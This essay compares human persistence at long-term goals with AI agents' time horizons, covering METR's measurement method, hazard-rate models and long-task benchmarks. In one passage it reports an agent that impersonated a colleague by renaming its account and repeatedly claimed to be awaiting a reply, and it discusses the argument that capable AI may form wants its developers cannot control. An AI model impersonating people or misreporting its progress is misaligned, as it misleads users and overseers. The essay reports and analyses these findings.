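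In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) tested whether people are too slow to make changes in their lives. He set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could toss a virtual coin. They tossed it 22,511 times, on questions ranging from dyeing their hair to leaving a partner. On important questions, people whose toss favored a change were 11 percentage points more likely to make it than people whose toss favored leaving things as they were. The first group was also happier, on average, six months later. If undecided people were judging their options correctly, the two groups should have been about equally happy.

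Levitt concluded that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting" (quoted in *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo*, 2020), but his experiment supports a narrower claim. It studied people so undecided that they would consult a coin, many of whom had heard of the site through his podcast and blog. Only about half of the tosses on important questions were about leaving a job, a partner or working life. Many of the others were about starting something, such as a degree, a business or a family, so the results favour change at least as much as quitting. Levitt received 13,935 survey responses after two months but only 8,159 after six, and he relied on people's own reports of how happy they were. Six months is also a short time to judge whether someone should have left a doctorate, because relief comes quickly and the disadvantage of not having the degree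 could last for decades.

People also stop too soon, though this is harder to detect because nobody sees what they would have achieved. Many of the patients who gave up their blood-pressure drugs within a year probably did so too soon, because the drugs' benefits come late and patients can't feel them. Founders seem more prone to persisting too long, since those trained to test their ideas dropped more projects and earned more on average.

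Many people adjust their goals without quitting. Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, reviewed 28 studies and found that people raised their goals after success and lowered them after failure. In these studies, the further people's performance was from the goal, the more they changed it (a correlation of 0.51). But someone who lowers her goal after every failure will react to bad luck as well as to evidence that the goal was too high.

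### Who persists

In 2007 Angela Duckworth and three co-authors introduced a questionnaire to measure grit, which they defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. They gave it to groups including army cadets and children in a national spelling contest. On average, grit explained about 4% of the variation in success, a correlation of 0.2.

*Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined 88 samples and found a correlation of about 0.18 between grit and performance. If half of a group met some standard, this would mean that roughly 56% of the grittier half met it, compared with 44% of the less gritty half. The paper also found that grit was very strongly correlated with conscientiousness, which psychologists had been measuring for decades, so grit may be largely the same trait under a new name.

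One part of the grit questionnaire asks about perseverance, and the other asks whether a person's interests stay the same from year to year. Perseverance predicted school grades better than the overall score did, according to Credé's employer, Iowa State University (2016). Consistent interests are closer to goal duration, and they seem to contribute less. That makes sense if people who work hard do well even when they sometimes change direction. Credé also doubted that anyone could teach grit, whereas students can learn to study effectively and attend class.

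Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues (2011), in *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, tracked about 1,000 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, to the age of 32. Parents, teachers and observers had rated the children's self-control, including how well they persisted at tasks. By 32, 43% of the fifth with the least self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. Multiple health problems affected 27% of the lowest fifth and 11% of the highest. These links remained after the researchers controlled for IQ and their families' social class.

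Something else could still cause both poor self-control and poor outcomes. *Disentangling the Influence of Socioeconomic Risks on Children's Early Self‐Control* (Ng‐Knight and Schoon, 2016), a British study of 18,552 children, found that several kinds of disadvantage, including parents' low education, were each linked to lower self-control. A single measure of class may not capture them all. Moffitt and her colleagues reduced this problem by comparing siblings in a second group of children, and found that the sibling with less self-control tended to do worse. But siblings also differ in genes, friends and health.

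We can't learn much from either trait about who can keep a goal of their own for ten years. A person can avoid prison and stay healthy without pursuing a long-term goal, and schools set most of the goals that grades measure. These studies also don't measure whether persistence was wise. The founder would score high on perseverance if she kept selling kits to villages that already had clean water.

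### Letting go

Psychologists who study how people give up goals distinguish disengagement, which means withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal, from re-engagement, which means taking up another. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell and colleagues, 2025) combines 235 studies of disengagement, re-engagement and a general willingness to adjust one's goals, called flexibility. The table shows the average correlations.

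| | Distress | Well-being | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.12 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.13 |
| Re-engagement | −0.21 | 0.26 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Flexibility | −0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

People who let go of goals more readily had somewhat less stress, anxiety and depression, but they weren't noticeably happier. Finding something else to pursue was more closely linked to well-being than letting go was. People who disengaged made less progress, as expected, since someone who gives up a goal usually stops making progress on it. Flexible people made slightly more progress, perhaps because they adjusted their goals before they had to abandon them.

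Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36% of the studies were longitudinal or experimental, and there were signs that weak results had gone unpublished. Depression may also make it harder to let go or start again, which could explain part of the link. Most of the studies of disengagement used a questionnaire about how easily people let go when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. It doesn't measure whether they would recognise that they had to stop. Riddell told Curtin University that the next step was to find out when people should stick with a goal or change course.

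The review also cites evidence that people find it harder to give up goals that fit their interests and sense of who they are. The founder may therefore be slower than an employee to drop the water tests. That would help her keep going through a bad quarter, but she could spend years on the tests after the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

### The case for looking only a little way ahead

When goals expire and people change, much long-range planning is wasted. Suppose that planning one future year in detail takes a day now and saves three days later, but only if the goal still matters by then. If the goal has a 10% risk of expiring each year, planning is worthwhile up to ten years ahead, when the expected saving is still 1.05 days (3 × 0.9^10). With a 30% risk, it is worthwhile only up to three years ahead (3 × 0.7^3 = 1.03 days). Someone in an unstable industry or country may therefore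 be right to plan only a few years ahead.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case for government in 1959. He argued that officials couldn't work out the best policy from first principles, and did better to compare a few small changes, try one, and adjust after seeing the result. A person could live like this too, and meanwhile build up savings, health, skills and friendships, which would help with almost anything she later wanted.

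Some goals bring their benefits only to people who finish them. A medical student who leaves before qualifying can't treat patients, and a half-built bridge can't carry traffic. Suppose a woman can either take a job that pays 1 a year or train unpaid for ten years and receive 30 at the end. If she looks only one year ahead, she will choose the job every year and earn 10 over the decade instead of 30.

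If the post has a 10% chance each year of becoming pointless, training is worth 10.5 on average (0.349 × 30), barely more than the job. If she switches to the job as soon as that happens, the average rises to about 14. To get that higher average, she has to look ten years ahead when she chooses, keep going through years without reward, and stop promptly if the post becomes pointless. Small steps alone wouldn't be enough, because every step before the last looks worse than the job.

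Other people may also need to know that she will stay. Clinics won't train their nurses to use a kit if they expect its maker to leave the business next year, and a co-founder won't give up a salary to join someone who reconsiders every month. The founder could tell them what would make her stop, such as fewer than 30 of her 100 clinics using the kits after two years. They could then rely on her through an ordinary bad quarter, and she would still be free to leave if the project failed.

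## How human time horizons compare with those of AI agents

The founder has given her clinics two years to start using the kits. The tasks on which METR tests AI agents take skilled people between one second and about 30 hours. METR summarizes an agent's results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, which has grown very fast. Some people therefore expect AI agents to take on projects of months or years soon. Whether the figure supports that expectation depends on how METR calculates it.

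### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes about three seconds, the person identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, they write a program to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, they try to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

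The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
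4. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula, where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

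Taking the logarithm of task length treats every doubling as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data and found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

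The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run or keep a goal. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent could also run for a week and achieve nothing. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that people can understand only if they know what they have already tried.

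### Fast growth on a narrow set of tasks

The table shows how the horizon has grown. The figures for GPT-2 and o3 come from Kwa and colleagues. Those for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
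| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI agents' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are closer to four months.

The latest estimates are very uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, and the new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error. But the best models could soon do some of the hardest tasks in the new set too, so METR had few tasks that could show the limits of their ability. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

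In November 2026 METR published further results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer, and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which gives some support to Wei Dai's worry about letting AI systems draw conclusions in philosophy.

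The older tasks are simpler than most real work in several ways. A program can score all of them. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, seldom has to save a scarce resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake. The environment changes little unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

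The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the difference is much larger in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which he says show far shorter horizons on real research. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted by extrapolating from METR's chart.

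Another limit is that the people METR timed were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. On one problem, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. Someone who has pursued a goal for six years is like the maintainer, because she knows a great deal about it that she has never written down.

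### How the human testers did

METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked on the longer tasks with the same tools as the agents, while METR recorded their screens. On most of these tasks, they earned a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than the others.

METR's own staff attempted the tasks that take less than a minute, and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. An appendix gives a count of about 460 attempts on most of these tasks, after some exclusions. The success rate fell as tasks got longer, often to below 50% on the longest. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the testers' results, they got a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours.

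Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. Taken literally, it would mean that Claude Opus 4.6 has eight times the horizon of a skilled professional, but METR was paying the testers for up to eight hours per task. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The bonuses also gave testers a reason to guess quickly or stop early. Suppose a tester has spent two hours on a task and thinks six more would give her a 30% chance of the bonus. If she has an 80% chance of earning the same bonus on another task in two hours, she should switch. Her failure on the first task would then result from a good decision about how to use her day, and would be weak evidence of what she could have done.

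For this reason, METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates how long a task takes. But if two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, it counts as a two-hour task, which probably understates its difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that accounting for failures raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though that estimate could still be wrong if stronger testers had attempted the harder tasks.

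METR also has few human times. It typically has about four attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks it relies on an expert's estimate because it couldn't get valid human times. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the testers were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. These problems affect the horizon of any one model more than the trend, because an error in a task's length affects every model that attempts it.

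### Half-lives

The way an agent's success rate changes with task length may also help explain why it fails. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's results with a model that physicists use for radioactive decay. The model uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

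The agent's half-life then equals its 50% time horizon, h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). On tasks four times as long as its horizon, the agent would succeed 6% of the time (0.5^4). To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks about 1/70 as long as its horizon, which is about ten minutes for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

We would expect a constant hazard rate if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole. It would suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. Ord noticed that METR's human testers didn't fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would give them 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%, possibly because people are better at correcting errors.

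According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since revised his view, concluding in February 2026 that AI agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. By then, Fergus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible Weibull curve, which gives a chance of success of 0.5^((t/h)^κ). The hazard rate is constant if the shape parameter, κ (kappa), is 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. A falling rate means that a person or model that has got further into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton reported a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

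| Shape (κ) | Task a quarter as long as the horizon | Equal to the horizon | 4 times as long | 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 (upper figure for models) | 82% | 50% | 9% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 (lower figure for models) | 74% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 31% | 14% |

If these shapes are right, people do much better than models on tasks that are long compared with their own horizon, but worse on tasks that are short compared with it. With a shape of 0.37, people fail a third of the time on tasks a quarter as long as their horizon, perhaps because some testers gave up early for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

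### Why the curves can't settle it

These curves show how success differs between short and long tasks. They don't track anyone's progress through a single task, so an apparent fall in the hazard rate may not be real.

Suppose every METR tester had a constant hazard rate, but half had a half-life of eight hours and the other half had one of 30 minutes. On 90-minute tasks, the stronger testers would succeed 88% of the time and the weaker ones 12.5%, or about 50% for the group. On six-hour tasks, the weaker testers would almost always fail, but the stronger ones would still succeed 59% of the time, which gives 30% for the group. That is close to the 31% in the table, even though no individual tester's hazard rate fell during a task. Ord pointed out this possibility in his original paper.

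Tasks differ from one another, as people do. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that even a perfectly measured curve of the kind METR fits cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task. Studies that measured people's exercise only once had a similar problem.

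Running each task more than once can help show whether an agent's chance of success differs between tasks of the same length. An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks will succeed twice in a row on 25% of them if it has a 50% chance on each, but on 50% if it can always do half of them and never the others. Using repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates fall. For five leading models in METR's older data, they seemed to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

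Zhao's conclusions depend on several assumptions that the data can't verify. A rising hazard rate could also mean only that tasks get harder for AI systems faster than they get longer for people. The paper is new and has a single author, who had AI assistants do much of the mathematics and then checked it. But its main point is an old one in statistics, and I think it is reason enough not to conclude that people recover from mistakes better than AI agents do. METR can run an agent on the same task six times, whereas a person who tried a task again would remember the answer. A better test would be to give people and AI agents a task with the same planted error and see which of them notice it.

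### Agents at work for longer

Records of what agents do during long tasks give more direct evidence about their mistakes. For *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim back an expense by following a written guide, finding the right amount in messy receipts, and responding to a new email that changes what it should do. Two people independently completed each task to check that it was possible.

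Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks, or earning 54.8% of the available marks with credit for partly finished work. Newer models will probably do better. But an earlier model in the same series had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, while Opus 4.8 failed about four in five of these tasks, most of which take people an hour or two. The same agent can evidently have very different horizons for different kinds of work.

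The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* were good at individual actions such as writing code or using an application. They failed because they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and correcting their own errors. They also struggled with some tasks that people find easy.

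Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. The fatal error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An AI model did the classifying, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct an error and go on to succeed.

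Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. It kept its goal throughout but never changed its plan in response to results or the lack of them. The run was long because the agent was stuck, so the number of steps an agent takes doesn't measure how long a task it can do.

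In another test, agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery dates, forgot what it had ordered or got stuck in a loop. Players of the beer game also lost track of what they had ordered. In the first version of the vending test, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, the best model turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, but it was unreliable, and its worst run ended with slightly less than $500. The one person who tried the test ended with $844, but one person is far too small a sample to show how people compare.

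### Hours of work and years of a life

We can compare METR's tasks with the founder's project using the four conditions for long-horizon agency. An agent debugging a program chooses actions for their expected effect and changes its plan when a repair fails. However, METR chose the goal, which is hours away. So a successful agent meets two of the conditions, but the test doesn't show whether it could meet the other two.

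A longer horizon wouldn't close this gap. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months. To confirm that, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person a full year, several people to attempt each one, and a clear way to score the results. Timing a person on a ten-year task would take ten years, and until then METR would have to rely on estimates, as it already does for some tasks.

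Much of a long project also consists of waiting. The founder needs three months to see whether clinics reorder, however fast she works. If she works 15 hours a week for ten years, her project takes about 7,800 hours of work, which an agent working ten times as fast might do in 780. But the agent couldn't find out any sooner whether fewer children fall ill. A time horizon measured in working hours leaves out the waiting, along with the changes of mind and circumstance that often end human projects.

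The comparison also depends on what counts as success. A program scores METR's tasks, but the founder had to choose her own measure, and her first one misled her when clinics stocked up at a discount. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, makes a related objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He writes that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects that last months or years, and that succeeding half the time is a low standard. A low success rate can be acceptable when someone can check the result and try again, as with code that either works or doesn't. It is much less useful for a ten-year project, because nobody learns whether the project has succeeded until it is too late to repeat it.

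The evidence about people mostly shows whether they carried on with a diet, a course or a business, and seldom how hard a task they could have done if they had kept trying. The evidence about AI agents tells us more about how difficult a task they can do than about whether they persist, so few results can be compared directly.

### Work that others can take over

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, has pointed out that some long tasks can pass from worker to worker. A team could catalogue a large library over ten years with a new person every morning, as long as each one wrote down which shelf came next. No one on the project would need a time horizon longer than a day.

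METR's rule about splitting tasks excludes work that many people could do at the same time, but not work like this, which people do in turns. A series of AI agents that each leave notes for the next could therefore complete some projects much longer than any one agent's time horizon.

How much a project loses when workers are replaced depends on what each newcomer has to learn. If each worker stays for four weeks and spends the first one catching up, the project loses a quarter of its time. If catching up takes all four weeks, the project makes no progress. The contractors who needed 81 minutes for a five-minute repair show how much time missing knowledge can add, even when all the code is there to read. In research, the main product of the first five years may be a researcher's understanding of the problem, and her notes may not be enough for anyone else to continue.

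The founder's company is somewhere in between. A new employee could take over the calls to clinics within a week, but her sense of which clinics mean it when they promise to order would be much harder to hand over. If she leaves, someone else has to want villages to have clean water, or at least agree to act as if they did. People already pursue some goals this way through charities, universities and religions that have outlasted their founders, and a count of individuals with long-horizon agency would miss these institutions.

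### Success and wanting

Nate Soares, of the AI safety institute MIRI, argued in 2023 that AI systems can't become good at long tasks without also coming to want things. He reasoned that any long plan runs into unexpected obstacles, so a system that reliably reaches a distant target must keep finding ways round them and returning to the target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", so he is describing the system's behavior, not its feelings. He adds that the system needn't want what its developers were trying to train it to want.

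METR's early results give this some support. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which could do longer tasks. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only 2. They list the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons why horizons have grown. But o1 also gave up too early in 16 of its 32 failures, twice as many as GPT-4. (Its failures were on harder tasks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

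Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument uses "want" in two senses. Suppose an AI system proposes good ways to get whatever a user asks for and adapts them when something goes wrong. It wants that result in Soares's sense, but the user can change what it wants by asking for something else. The worry is about systems whose wants people can't control or test, and success at long tasks doesn't by itself show that a system has such wants.

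I think Christiano is right about what the evidence shows so far, because METR's agents were adapting to reach goals that METR had set. People often work toward goals set by others too. An employee can spend three years getting a project past obstacles, then lose interest in it when she changes jobs. She has shown that she can do long tasks, but not that the goal was hers. Soares could answer that a ten-year task gives a system far more room to develop its own aims than a ten-hour task does, though nobody has been able to test that.

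### Can people lengthen their horizons?

In the discussion of Eli Tyre's post about working on the biggest problems, one participant remarked that humans, like AI, have time horizons and are trainable. Humans do have time horizons in METR's sense, since researchers can fit the same curve to their results as to an AI agent's. But the 1.5-hour figure they got for people depends so heavily on how METR paid its testers that it is a poor measure of human ability.

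The second part has some support, since practice helped board-game players plan and training helped founders test their ideas. But the large trials with students and gym members produced little lasting change. None of these studies showed that training makes people keep a goal of their own for years.

The time horizons of AI agents have grown from two seconds to at least 16 hours in about seven years. This growth happened across successive models, each of which developers trained to replace the last. A person can't be replaced this way, so she has to change her habits while still living with them.

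People and AI agents are most alike in what they need in order to learn. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and gets a score. Newsroom America reports that this has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vaguely defined or slow to appear, such as in choosing a new research direction. People, too, develop good intuitions only where feedback is quick and accurate. The remark is therefore most convincing for tasks that last hours and have a clear result. Neither people nor AI agents can practise on enough ten-year campaigns to learn which methods work.
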